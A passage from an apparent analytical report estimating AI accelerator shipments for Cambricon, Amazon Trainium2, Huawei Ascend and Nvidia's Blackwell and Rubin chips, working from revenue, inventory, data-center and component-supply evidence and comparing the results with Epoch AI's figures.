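| Production equals 590 sales (Epoch AI) | 25,042 | 46,600 | 139,000 | +26% |
| 5,400 of the 590s produced went unsold | 19,600 | 59,500 | 109,000 | −1% |

The top row can't be right, since Cambricon reported edge revenue. But an analyst would get that answer by dividing cloud revenue by total units sold, the simplest calculation to make from the published numbers.

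Cambricon's costs fit the bottom row better. If the price had risen by 26% while the cost of each chip stayed the same, the gross margin on cloud products would have risen from 56.7% to about 66%, but it fell to 55.2%. On Epoch AI's counts, the cost per chip must have risen by 30%, with each of the four cost items that Cambricon reports rising by 22% to 39%. An overstated chip count for 2024 would produce this pattern. With a 2024 count of 19,600 chips, direct materials and manufacturing cost almost the same per chip in both years, and the total cost per chip rises by only 2%.

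Costs may really have risen, since Cambricon mentions increasing prices for semiconductor materials. Outside estimates also put 2024 shipments at 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s, and a total of 19,600 is hard to reconcile with 20,000 going to ByteDance alone. So the bottom row is possible but unproven. If it is right, the average price hardly changed between the two years, and there is little price change to attribute to a discount or the H20 ban.

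### Chips made but not yet sold in 2025

Epoch AI uses units produced for 2024 but units sold for 2025. If it had used units produced in both years, the 2025 price would be 50,700 yuan, up 9% from 2024 instead of 26%.

Units sold match revenue better than units produced, and the 2025 accounts show roughly where the rest of the chips produced that year went. The cost of finished goods in stock rose by 281 million yuan during the year. At about 26,300 yuan per chip, that is about 10,700 Siyuan 590s. Cambricon had also dispatched goods worth 130 million yuan, or about 4,900 chips, that it had not yet recorded as sales. Adding these to the 110,232 sold gives about 125,800, close to the 127,673 produced. Nearly all of the 2025 production was therefore probably Siyuan 590s, which makes it more plausible that the same was true of 2024.

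A count of chips produced would be about 16% higher than Epoch AI's count of 590s sold. An estimate of the computing capacity customers had received by the end of the year should use a figure between the two, because some of the dispatched chips had presumably arrived.

### Limits of the comparison

The published count may include units that aren't chips. Cambricon's definition of a board includes baseboards, which hold several accelerator modules. If customers bought one baseboard for every eight modules and Cambricon counted it as a unit, a ninth of the 110,232 units would be baseboards. The number of chips would then fall to about 98,000, and the price per chip would rise to 66,100 yuan, well inside the reported market range. Cloud revenue also includes complete servers, which raise the apparent price per chip just as Nvidia's server parts do.

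In most respects, though, Cambricon is an easy case. Cloud products brought in 99.7% of its 2025 revenue, and one chip accounted for nearly all of that, so an outsider's only source of error was the assumed price. Estimates for Nvidia or AMD also have errors from revenue scope and product mix.

Cambricon's prices are probably harder to predict than Nvidia's. Its revenue grew 5.5-fold in 2025 while its main customers changed almost completely. 寒武纪's *2024年年度报告摘要* (2025), a summary of its 2024 annual report, shows that 84% of 2024 revenue came in the last quarter, so the average price for that year is close to the price of a few large orders. Nvidia sells to many of the same large buyers each year, and Epoch AI's central price for the H100 and H200 fell by only 9% between 2024 and 2025. The 26% error from using last year's price suggests that similar errors are possible for other small vendors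 with a few big customers, but it is a poor guide to the usual error for Nvidia.

Cambricon is also too small for errors in its estimated shipments to matter much in a world total. Epoch AI rates the Siyuan 590 at 0.26 of an H100, so 110,000 of them have about the same computing capacity as 29,000 H100s.

Cambricon's flagship sales will be harder to estimate for later years. According to a Bloomberg report that Epoch AI cites, Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026, of which up to 300,000 would be the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690. But Epoch AI's summary table lists all 500,000 under those two models. If the other 200,000 are cheaper chips, counting the whole year's production as flagship sales, as Epoch AI did for 2024, would overstate flagship sales by two-thirds.

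## Amazon's Trainium2 and Huawei's Ascend: counts made without chip revenue

Amazon puts its Trainium chips in its own data centers, where it uses some and rents the rest to cloud customers, so it has no revenue from chip sales to divide by a price. Epoch AI's first estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips, based on evidence about two data centers, was 1.8 times the number Amazon disclosed a month later. Epoch AI's revenue-based estimates for Nvidia came within about 15% of the disclosed counts. For Huawei's Ascend chips, Epoch AI relies on other analysts' shipment estimates.

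### Amazon's chip revenue

Amazon (2026) reported in February that Trainium and Graviton, its ordinary server processor, had a combined annual revenue rate of over $10 billion. This revenue can't be converted into a count of Trainium2 chips, because some of it comes from Graviton and because a year's rent for a chip is not its price. Dividing it by about $4,000, SemiAnalysis's estimate of what a Trainium2 costs Amazon, would give a meaningless figure of 2.5 million chips.

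The scope of the figure also changes. In April Amazon (2026) reported a rate of over $20 billion, but this included Nitro, the networking and security chips in Amazon's servers. By July the rate had passed $25 billion.

### Counting Trainium2 at two data centers

Epoch AI started with two large sites that Amazon built for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi. Amazon has confirmed that New Carlisle uses Trainium2, and Epoch AI assumes that Madison does too.

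Epoch AI estimates how many chips a site holds from satellite images, permits and company statements. It first estimates the power available for computing, then how many chips that power could support. Cooling equipment is the main visible clue, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the resulting margins as surprisingly narrow. But TechSpot reports that, according to the researchers, capacity estimates from cooling can vary by a factor of two depending on fan speed.

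Outsiders can't easily check how analysts turn satellite images into power estimates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method without explaining how it analyzes the images, while SemiAnalysis sells its model privately. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI found that New Carlisle was the first site to reach one gigawatt, but SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

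The two sites hold only part of Amazon's fleet, so Epoch AI divided the sites' chip count by two assumed shares. The table shows the end-of-2025 inputs to Epoch AI's later version of this model.

| Input | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle | 714,000 | 500,000 to 1 million |
| Trainium2 chips at Madison | 320,000 | 190,000 to 540,000 |
| The two sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips | | 70% to 85% |
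| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips | | 60% to 90% |
| All Trainium2 chips | 1.9 million | 1.3 to 2.7 million |

Multiplying the middle values of the two shares puts about 57% of all Trainium2 chips at the two sites. Dividing the sites' 1.03 million chips by 57% gives 1.8 million, close to Epoch AI's simulated 1.9 million.

Epoch AI's range extends a factor of 1.44 either side of its center, and combining the errors as independent gives the same factor. The chip counts at the two sites contribute about 60% of the variance, and the assumed shares contribute the rest. Epoch AI's 2024 price range for the H100 and H200 is narrower, extending a factor of 1.13 either side.

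### Where the factor of 1.8 arose

The original estimate of 2.5 million came from the same kind of evidence. If Epoch AI used the same site counts in January 2026, it must have assumed that the two sites held only 41% of the fleet. The original estimate was about 1.3 times the later model's 1.9 million, which was itself about 1.4 times Amazon's 1.4 million.

| Case | Chips at the two sites | Share of the fleet | Total |
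|---|---|---|---|
| January estimate | 1.03 million | 41% | 2.5 million |
| Middle values of the later model | 1.03 million | 57% | 1.8 million |
| Share needed to match Amazon | 1.03 million | 74% | 1.4 million |
| Only 500,000 chips at New Carlisle | 0.82 million | 57% | 1.4 million |

The last two rows give the same total for different reasons. In one, the sites held a larger share of the fleet than Epoch AI assumed, and in the other, they held fewer chips.

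Amazon's February results offer some support for a lower chip count. In them, Amazon describes Project Rainier, a name it often uses for New Carlisle alone, as having "500,000+ Trainium2 chips". But Amazon had already confirmed nearly 500,000 chips there by October and planned to reach 1 million by the end of the year, so the February figure may have been an outdated minimum.

Amazon's revenue growth also suggested a larger share. Amazon said that Trainium2 revenue grew 150% in the third quarter of 2025, when the Rainier sites were coming online, so 60% of that quarter's revenue was new. If all the new revenue came from Rainier, and revenue was proportional to chips, the two sites held at least 60% of the rented fleet, which could then have been no larger than about 1.7 million chips. That limit excludes chips Amazon used itself, but SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic's use was much larger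 than Amazon's own. The assumed share was therefore probably too low in January, before Amazon gave a total.

Epoch AI replaced its estimate with Amazon's figure on March 23, 2026.

### What "landed" means

Amazon said in February that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%* quotes the earnings call as saying "over 1.4 million", so the number is a minimum, though Amazon would probably have said 1.5 million if it had reached that.

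"Landed" could mean delivered or already running. The date is also uncertain, because the statement appears outside the quarterly accounts and probably describes February 5, not December 31. Epoch AI projects deliveries of about 390,000 Trainium2 chips in the first quarter of 2026, which implies roughly 150,000 in the five weeks before the announcement. If "landed" meant delivered by February 5, Amazon had received about 1.25 million chips by the end of 2025. If it meant running, and chips took about five weeks to install, Amazon had received about 1.4 million by then. Epoch AI keeps 1.4 million as its central estimate and suggests error bars of about 10%.

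Amazon's April results provide a second check: the company said it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips in 12 months, more than half of them Trainium. Epoch AI's quarterly figures, including its projection for early 2026, add up to about 1.27 million Trainium2 chips over roughly the same period, or 60% of Amazon's total. Scaling those figures up to match the January estimate would give about 2.3 million, more than all the AI chips Amazon landed, including those from Nvidia.

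A newer figure can't be turned into a Trainium count because it doesn't separate Trainium from Nvidia's GPUs. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports the chief executive's remark in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That is about 2.25 million chips a year, only 7% more than the April figure, although Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 was over 70% higher than the previous year's. Amazon may have been paying more per chip, or chips may have been arriving faster than it could install them.

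Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside its own cloud at the end of 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on the October earnings call. If it sells the chips, analysts will have some revenue to divide by an assumed price, but only for the chips sold.

### Analysts' estimates of Amazon's chips

Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024 (Inferentia is an older line for running trained models). This estimate covers a different period and more products than Amazon's figure of 1.4 million, so the two aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI attributes about 300,000 of the 2024 chips to Trainium2, which would leave about 1 million older ones. A production chart from SemiAnalysis implies only about 200,000 older chips. Omdia may have counted many more Trainium2 chips than Epoch AI did, but its breakdown is unknown.

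The disagreement changes the estimate of Amazon's fleet at the end of 2025 from 1.6 million chips to 2.4 million, or by 50%. It changes the estimate of computing capacity by only about 16%, because an older chip is about 30% as fast as a Trainium2.

Morgan Stanley came much closer for Trainium2. In February 2025 the bank forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million of the chips that year, based on how much packaging capacity Amazon's chips would receive. SemiAnalysis estimated that 2025 production was four times that of 2024, which implies about 275,000 chips in 2024 and a total of 1.375 million, within 2% of Amazon's figure. The match may be partly luck, because the 1.1 million was a forecast and because chips made by the end of 2025 should outnumber those delivered. Even so, in January 2026 this total would have been far more accurate than Epoch AI's estimate from the data-center evidence.

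### Rival estimates for Huawei

Huawei's main AI chips in 2024 and 2025 were the Ascend 910B and the newer, faster 910C. Epoch AI collected estimates from SemiAnalysis, the brokerage Bernstein, the Chinese technology site 36kr and several others.

| Source | 910B, 2024 | 910C, 2024 | 910B, 2025 | 910C, 2025 | Total, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 450,000 | 50,000 | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
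| Bernstein | 450,000 | | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| 36kr | 400,000 | | | | |
| Financial Times | 200,000 | | | | |
| Bloomberg | | | | 300,000 | |
| US Commerce Department | | | | | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI's synthesis | 400,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

Epoch AI gave SemiAnalysis the most weight for 2025 because its estimate was the most detailed, so the synthesis is a weak check on SemiAnalysis.

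Bernstein's total for 2025 is only 13% below SemiAnalysis's, but its mix of chips implies about 30% less computing capacity. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 910B has about 0.35 of an H100's speed and a 910C about 0.77. At those rates, SemiAnalysis's mix comes to 556,000 H100-equivalents and Bernstein's to 392,000. Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2025 is 450,000 to 620,000, which excludes the figure for Bernstein's mix. That interval seems too narrow, given that the main evidence is a handful of conflicting reports.

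The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips is a quarter of Epoch AI's total. Epoch AI suggests the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Huawei had relied on TSMC for many of its logic dies, the parts that do the computing, and on foreign suppliers for high-bandwidth memory. A China-only count would exclude an Ascend with a Taiwanese die or Korean memory, even if Huawei finished and sold it in 2025.

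Reports of memory imports make this explanation more plausible. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported about 7 million memory stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before American restrictions took effect. Each 910B uses four stacks, so that month's shipments could have supplied 1.75 million chips. Other companies probably bought some of the memory, and Huawei would still have needed enough logic dies, but memory supply alone would not have limited it to 200,000 chips.

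If the numbers differ because of scope, both could be right. The higher one would be the better measure of the chips Chinese companies received in 2025, and the lower one a better guide to what Huawei could make after its imported parts ran out.

Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its output of the 910C in 2026. Doubling Bloomberg's base of 300,000 gives 600,000 chips, the number Epoch AI thinks Huawei had already made in 2025. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate would give 1.2 million, but that would combine one source's growth rate with another's starting point. Epoch AI published a report on Huawei's Horinger data center in November 2026, but estimating Huawei's total output from one site would require assuming that site's share of the total, and that kind of assumption failed for Trainium2.

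### Counting from components

Analysts can also estimate chip production from the silicon, packaging and memory available to make the chips. The table shows this calculation for an illustrative chip with two dies and 192 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as Nvidia's B200 has.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the silicon wafers into dies | 10,000 wafers × 60 dies | 600,000 dies |
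| Discard the faulty dies | 600,000 × 70% yield | 420,000 good dies |
| Group the dies into chips | 420,000 ÷ 2 | 210,000 sets |
| Package each set with its memory | 210,000 × 95% yield | about 200,000 chips |

Packaging uses separate wafers. If 15 packages fit on each, the 210,000 sets need 14,000 of these wafers. The sets also need about 40 million gigabytes of memory, including the memory lost when packaging fails. If only 10,000 packaging wafers were available, output would fall to about 143,000 chips, however many dies there were. A count based on one component is therefore only an upper limit unless that component was the scarcest.

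Yield is a large source of error. Epoch AI's study of AI chip components gives typical die yields of 50% to 85% at the most advanced factories. At 85%, the same wafers produce 1.7 times as many working chips as at 50%, although an analyst who knows the die size can narrow the range.

The supply figures are uncertain too. TSMC does not report wafer shipments by manufacturing process, so Epoch AI divides the revenue from each process by an assumed price per wafer. For the first quarter of 2025, $4.87 billion of 3-nanometer revenue at $20,000 per wafer gives 244,000 wafers, 13% more than SemiAnalysis's estimate. Counting from components can therefore still mean dividing revenue by an assumed price, using TSMC's revenue instead of Nvidia's.

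Epoch AI estimates TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging, known as CoWoS, by interpolating between analysts' year-end estimates, such as 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. It estimates the value of the whole memory market by dividing a supplier's revenue by that supplier's estimated market share.

### Production delays and unsold chips

Factories use these components weeks before a vendor sells the finished chip. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the sale and that packaging starts about 8 weeks before. It therefore assigns two-thirds of the packaging for a quarter's sales to the previous quarter. When sales are growing, production in a quarter then exceeds shipments. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received 335,000 Trainium2 chips in the last quarter of 2025 and projects 390,000 for the next quarter. The packaging done in the last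 quarter of 2025 would then cover about 372,000 chips, 11% more than Amazon received.

Chips that a vendor makes but doesn't sell widen the difference. To include them, Epoch AI takes the value of a company's inventory, estimates how much of it is AI chips, and divides that amount by the production cost per chip, not the selling price. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's estimated cost of $3,480 each, they would appear in the accounts as about $2.4 billion. Dividing that by a selling price of $25,600 would give only 95,000 chips.

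Estimates of H20 volume depend heavily on which accounting figure they use. Epoch AI divides a $1.9 billion inventory write-down by the production cost per chip and gets 600,000 to 700,000 finished chips, in line with separate reports. Dividing Nvidia's full $4.5 billion charge by the same cost would give 1.4 to 1.7 million, which is too high because the charge also covered materials and purchase commitments.

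Epoch AI can't make this adjustment for Google and Amazon, because their balance sheets don't show chips still at their manufacturing partners. It instead projects their shipments for the next quarter, and thinks this probably understates the components they used.

### What component data can check

Epoch AI's component study takes chip counts from Epoch AI's own sales dataset, which are mostly based on revenue, and calculates how many components those chips needed. It therefore does not provide an independent count of chips.

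Comparing that demand with outside estimates does add information. For Nvidia in 2024, Epoch AI calculated 187,000 packaging wafers and JPMorgan estimated 192,000. For AMD in 2025, the figures were 55,000 and 52,000. The estimates differed more for Google in 2024, at 51,000 and 70,000, but JPMorgan's figure covers all of Broadcom's custom chips and may include some made for Meta. JPMorgan doesn't publish its method, so its estimates may also rely on the companies' revenue.

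The total supply of components limits how many chips can be made, but usually only loosely. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in 2025 and about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, by value. Raising the Blackwell count from 2.54 million to Nvidia's 3 million would increase it by 18%. Even if all of Nvidia's component use rose by that much, the four companies would use only about 97% of packaging capacity and about 102% of the memory supply. That excess is too small to distinguish from an error in the estimated size of the memory market, so neither limit would have clearly exposed the Blackwell shortfall.

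Supply limits would not have caught the Trainium2 error either. With 2.5 million chips instead of 1.4 million, Amazon's share of the world's memory would have been about 11% instead of 6%, and the four companies' total would still have been below 100%. A direct estimate of Amazon's share is more useful. TrendForce put that share at 8%, which suggests fewer than 2.5 million chips. But 8% is a third more than Epoch AI's 6%, so even a company-level memory estimate leaves a wide range for a small buyer.

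Logic wafer supply is the weakest check on the chip counts, because the four companies used only about 10% of TSMC's most advanced wafers in 2025. Even doubling the counts would have left plenty of wafers for phones and other products.

### Why a census of clusters isn't enough

Adding up known AI clusters requires no assumptions about price or yield, but it undercounts because most clusters are missing from public records. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled data on 500 systems from company announcements, existing lists and web searches. They estimated that these covered 10% to 20% of global capacity in March 2025.

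Dividing the known chips by average coverage doesn't solve the problem, because coverage varies too much between vendors.

| Chip | Chips in the dataset | Public estimate of production | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 830,000 | 2.5 to 4.5 million | 20% to 37% |
| A100 | 234,000 | 1.5 to 3 million | 8% to 16% |
| AMD MI300 | 72,000 | 400,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | 95,000 | over 4 million | under 4% |
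| H20 | none confirmed | 1 million | 0% |

If the dataset covered 15% of each type of chip, there would be 5.5 million H100s and H200s, more than the highest estimate in the table. There would be only about 630,000 TPUs, less than a sixth of Google's minimum. The dataset also includes 43% of Meta's H100s and none of Apple's. Nvidia's and AMD's customers often announce large clusters, while companies that use their own chips have less reason to. Some Chinese companies may avoid publicity because of American export controls.

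Pilz and colleagues could calculate coverage only by comparing their dataset with estimates of total production, so using that coverage to scale up the dataset would mostly reproduce those estimates. Some of the estimates are shaky, such as the A100 range, which is based partly on a report that Nvidia shipped 500,000 A100s in the third quarter of 2023. That figure looks like Omdia's count for the H100 and A100 combined.

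Epoch AI's newer survey of data centers covers an estimated 44% of global capacity, but that percentage also depends on an estimate of the world total. For an individual site or company, a survey can show where chips are and roughly when they started running, which revenue data can't.

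## Nvidia's quarter to October 2026: an estimate with no disclosed count

For the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, NVIDIA reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. The company gave neither a shipment count nor an average price for its new Vera Rubin racks (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). The calculation below puts sales at about 1.9 million chips, with a realistic range of 1.5 to 2.5 million. A chip here means a package, and each Blackwell or Rubin package holds two dies.

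### The reporting change of May 2026

Until 2026 an analyst could start from Nvidia's Compute revenue. In May NVIDIA (2026) replaced the split between Compute and Networking with a split by type of customer. Hyperscale covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and ACIE (AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise) covers all other data-center customers. A separate Edge Computing line covers PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots and cars. When an analyst asked why on the May call, Huang said that Nvidia wanted investors to understand how varied AI customers are, according to Nvidia's transcript.

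The data-center total still covers the same products. Nvidia reported both the old and new breakdowns for the quarter to April 2026, and the old categories ($60.4 billion of compute and $14.8 billion of networking) add up to the new total of $75.2 billion. Kress gave the old split on the call "for your models".

Accounts of the October quarter break revenue down only by customer group. 第一财经 (2026), a Chinese business outlet, reports $60.1 billion for hyperscale and $47.5 billion for ACIE. The hyperscale share rose from about 50% in the April quarter to 56%, which helps show who bought the chips. The split doesn't help estimate how many chips were sold, because both groups also buy networking equipment.

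### The compute share

The compute share for October therefore has to come from earlier quarters. The table combines Nvidia's reported figures with its growth rates.

| Quarter ending | Data-center revenue | Compute revenue | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $39.1B | $34.1B | 87% |
| July 2025 | $41.1B | $33.9B | 82% |
| October 2025 | $51.2B | $43.0B | 84% |
| January 2026 | $62.3B | $51.3B | 82% |
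| April 2026 | $75.2B | $60.4B | 80% |

The share has fallen, though not steadily. If it kept losing two points a quarter after April, it was about 76% by October, and if it stopped falling, it was 80%. This estimate uses 80%, the last known value, with a range of 75% to 85%, though the lower half looks more likely.

On October's revenue, a share of 75% means $80.7 billion of compute revenue, 80% means $86.1 billion, and 85% means $91.5 billion.

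### Rubin, Blackwell, Hopper and CPUs

Nvidia sold three generations of AI chip in the quarter, and Rubin's revenue is the easiest to estimate. In August Kress expected the Vera Rubin platform to bring in about 20% of the quarter's data-center revenue, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* calculated as $19.9 billion. *英伟达财报电话会* (刘, 2026), a Chinese translation of the November earnings call, puts the actual figure at nearly $20 billion. That was about 19% of data-center revenue rather than 20%, because the total beat the forecast.

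The $20 billion includes revenue from products other than Rubin GPUs. Tom's Hardware lists Vera CPUs and BlueField 4 data processors among the platform's parts, and Kress described the platform in May as seven chips across five racks. Some of the revenue is from networking, and some may come from racks that hold no Rubin GPUs. Applying the same 80% compute share leaves $16 billion. The true figure could be as low as $12 billion if CPU and storage racks sold well, or close to $20 billion if Nvidia had already excluded networking from the $20 billion.

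Hopper revenue includes the $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China described earlier. Other customers may still have bought a few Hopper chips, but Nvidia has given no figure for them.

CPU revenue is now large enough to need its own deduction. In May, Kress expected nearly $20 billion of total CPU revenue in the fiscal year. If that is spread in proportion to data-center revenue, using Nvidia's forecast for the last quarter, about $5.5 billion falls in the October quarter. At $40,000 per GPU, an analyst who didn't deduct it could overcount GPUs by almost 140,000.

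Only CPUs sold on their own should be subtracted, but it isn't clear how much of the $5.5 billion they account for. Kress's "total" may include the CPUs inside Blackwell and Rubin racks, which the revenue per GPU already covers, so subtracting those would count them twice. The estimate subtracts $3 billion, with a range of zero to $6 billion. This deduction will probably grow, since Kress expects CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达Q3财报电话会议* (2026).

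The calculation assigns the remaining revenue to Blackwell, so errors in the deductions affect the Blackwell count. The remainder also includes revenue from cheaper data-center cards, such as the RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell Server Edition, which the calculation treats as revenue from flagship chips.

### Prices and the cost of memory

The evidence on Blackwell prices described earlier dates from 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's central figure for the GB300 was $43,200 per package, or $36,700 after the 15% cut needed to match Nvidia's disclosed count. The estimate uses $40,000, roughly the midpoint of those two figures, with a range of $33,000 to $49,000. The low end is just below the average revenue per Blackwell that Nvidia's count implied, and the high end is the top of Epoch AI's range for the B300.

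Prices may have risen since then, mainly because memory became more expensive. A B300 holds about 290 gigabytes of memory, so a price rise of $10 per gigabyte adds $2,900 to the chip's production cost. If Nvidia passed on only that extra cost, a $40,000 chip would cost 7% more. If it kept its gross margin at 75%, the price would rise by $11,600, or 29%.

Nvidia's accounts suggest most of this effect had not yet appeared by October. Its gross margin was 74.9% in the April quarter, 75.0% in July's and 74.8% in October's. A steady margin could mean supply contracts had protected Nvidia from higher memory prices, or that it had raised its own prices in step with them. But the company forecasts a margin of 71% to 72% for the January quarter. At 71.5%, production would cost 28.5 cents per dollar of revenue instead of 25.2 cents, an increase of 13%. Nvidia therefore expects its costs to rise faster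 than its prices, at least for a while.

Larger price changes may follow. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, which begins in February 2027. 第一财经 reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mostly because of multi-year memory purchases. An analyst who kept assuming $40,000 per Blackwell after a 13% price rise would overestimate the number shipped by 13%.

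Rental prices also suggest a higher sale price. In November Kress said that the price of renting a B300 had risen by more than 60% since launch, and that some customers had renewed Hopper contracts at up to twice the original price. Rents reflect how scarce computing time is, not what Nvidia charged for the chip, so they can't replace a sale price. But they show that Nvidia had room to charge more, which makes the lower end of the price range less likely.

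刘 also reports, in a summary of the call, that Nvidia charges all its customers the same prices. If so, the hyperscaler discount that Epoch AI assumed for earlier years may no longer apply, though removing it hardly changes the total.

Rubin's price is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI's central price rose by about a third from Hopper in 2024 to the GB200. The same increase on $40,000 gives about $53,000, and adding a little for memory makes $55,000. The range is wide, from $42,000 to $72,000, because there is no disclosed price.

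### The calculation

The first step is to reduce data-center revenue to revenue from AI chips and the systems that contain them.

| Step | Deduction | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center revenue | | $107.6B |
| Remove networking, assumed to be 20% | $21.5B | $86.1B |
| Remove software and cloud services, 3% of compute revenue | $2.6B | $83.5B |
| Remove CPUs sold separately | $3.0B | $80.5B |

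The second step divides the $80.5 billion among the three generations. Hopper is priced at $27,000, the figure implied by the H200 orders discussed earlier.

| Generation | Revenue | Assumed revenue per package | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | $2.4B | $27,000 | 0.09 million |
| Rubin | $16.0B | $55,000 | 0.29 million |
| Blackwell | $62.1B | $40,000 | 1.55 million |
| Total | $80.5B | | 1.93 million |

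The total is about 3.8 million dies. If Nvidia later announces that it shipped 3.8 million GPUs in this quarter, that figure would match the estimate, not be twice as high.

Dividing all $107.6 billion by $40,000 would give 2.7 million chips, 39% more. In fiscal 2025, the H20 offset the error from including networking, but it no longer does.

Nvidia calls Vera Rubin the fastest product ramp in its history, and Rubin's $20 billion is well above the $11 billion that Blackwell brought in during the quarter to January 2025. But at Epoch AI's price for the GB200, $11 billion was about 300,000 packages, slightly more than the 290,000 Rubins estimated here, so Rubin may have set a record for revenue but not for the number of chips.

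If every Blackwell and Rubin went into a rack of 72, Nvidia would have shipped nearly 2,000 racks a week, about twice the output that Kress gave in August 2025. A new figure for weekly rack output would therefore help check this estimate.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting with the one that affects the total most. Changing the compute share also changes Rubin's compute revenue.

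| Input | Range | Total packages |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell revenue per package | $49,000 to $33,000 | 1.65 to 2.26 million |
| Compute share of data-center revenue | 75% to 85% | 1.81 to 2.06 million |
| Rubin revenue per package | $72,000 to $42,000 | 1.86 to 2.02 million |
| CPUs sold separately | $6B to none | 1.86 to 2.01 million |
| Software and cloud share | 5% to 1% | 1.89 to 1.98 million |
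| Rubin's compute revenue | $20B to $12B | 1.90 to 1.96 million |

The Blackwell price accounts for about three-quarters of the variance, and the missing compute figure for about an eighth. Even a very large error in the Rubin price would have a limited effect on the total, because the new chips brought in only a fifth of the revenue. Doubling their price to $110,000 would lower the total count by less than 8%. It would also halve the number of Rubins, so the estimate of 290,000 for that generation is little more than an order of magnitude.

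Combining the six errors as if they were independent gives a range of 1.6 million to 2.3 million chips. If the first five inputs were all wrong in the same direction, the count would be 1.4 million or 2.6 million.

The combined range is probably too narrow. More expensive memory would raise both Blackwell and Rubin prices, so the errors in the two prices are not independent. Treating them as a single error widens the range slightly, to between 1.55 and 2.4 million. The Blackwell price range is also based on older reports, and Epoch AI's experience with the B200 suggests that such ranges tend to be too narrow. A safer range is a factor of 1.3 either way, or 1.5 to 2.5 million.

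### Comparison with Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI is more confident in its Nvidia estimates than in those for any other company. That confidence applies only partly to the October quarter, which has no reported compute figure or disclosed chip count.

Using Epoch AI's central price for the GB300 in the calculation above gives 1.82 million packages, 6% below the central estimate. Lowering that price by 15%, as Nvidia's 2025 disclosure suggests, gives 2.07 million. Which figure is better depends on whether Epoch AI's prices were too high in 2025, and whether market prices have since risen to match them.

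The estimate can also be compared, more loosely, with Epoch AI's November 2026 finding that 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Nvidia's disclosed Hopper and Blackwell totals came to about 11.5 million H100-equivalents in October 2025. Applying similar prices and an 80% compute share to the July quarter gives roughly another 6.3 million Blackwells and Rubins sold over the following year. If each counts as 2.5 H100s, the total rose 2.4-fold, to about 27 million. A Rubin is presumably faster than a Blackwell, which would bring the growth closer to Epoch AI's figure.

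The two are at least compatible, but growth would be about 2.1-fold if prices were 20% higher throughout the year, or 2.7-fold if they were 20% lower. Epoch AI's figure also may not cover the same set of chips, so it can't show which price is right.

### When Nvidia records the revenue

Nvidia's next quarter will last 14 weeks instead of 13 because its fiscal year has an extra week. The company forecasts revenue of $130 billion for that quarter, which is 12% more than in the October quarter but only about 4% more per week. Someone estimating the growth of chip shipments from the two totals would overstate it.

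Converting the October quarter to calendar quarters causes a smaller problem. Assuming a constant sales rate, as Epoch AI does, would assign 27% of the chips to October. Vera Rubin racks only began shipping for revenue in August and output was rising, so more than 27% of the Rubin chips probably shipped in October.

The calculation also assumes that Nvidia's reported revenue is correct. News reports in November 2026 said that the US securities regulator was examining the company's accounting. The inquiry was at an early stage and its focus was not public, so it gives no reason to adjust the figures. Errors in timing would affect quarterly counts far more than the running total. If, hypothetically, Nvidia had recorded $5 billion of Blackwell sales in the October quarter that belonged in the next one, the October count would be 125,000 packages too high, or about 6%, and the next count would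 be too low by the same number. The running total, roughly 13 million Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips in October, would be off by only about 1% and would be correct again by January. If Nvidia recorded $5 billion early in every quarter, later quarterly counts would be about right, because each would lose as much revenue as it gained, and the running total would stay 125,000 too high. Only revenue for chips that Nvidia never delivered would add a lasting error that could grow each quarter.
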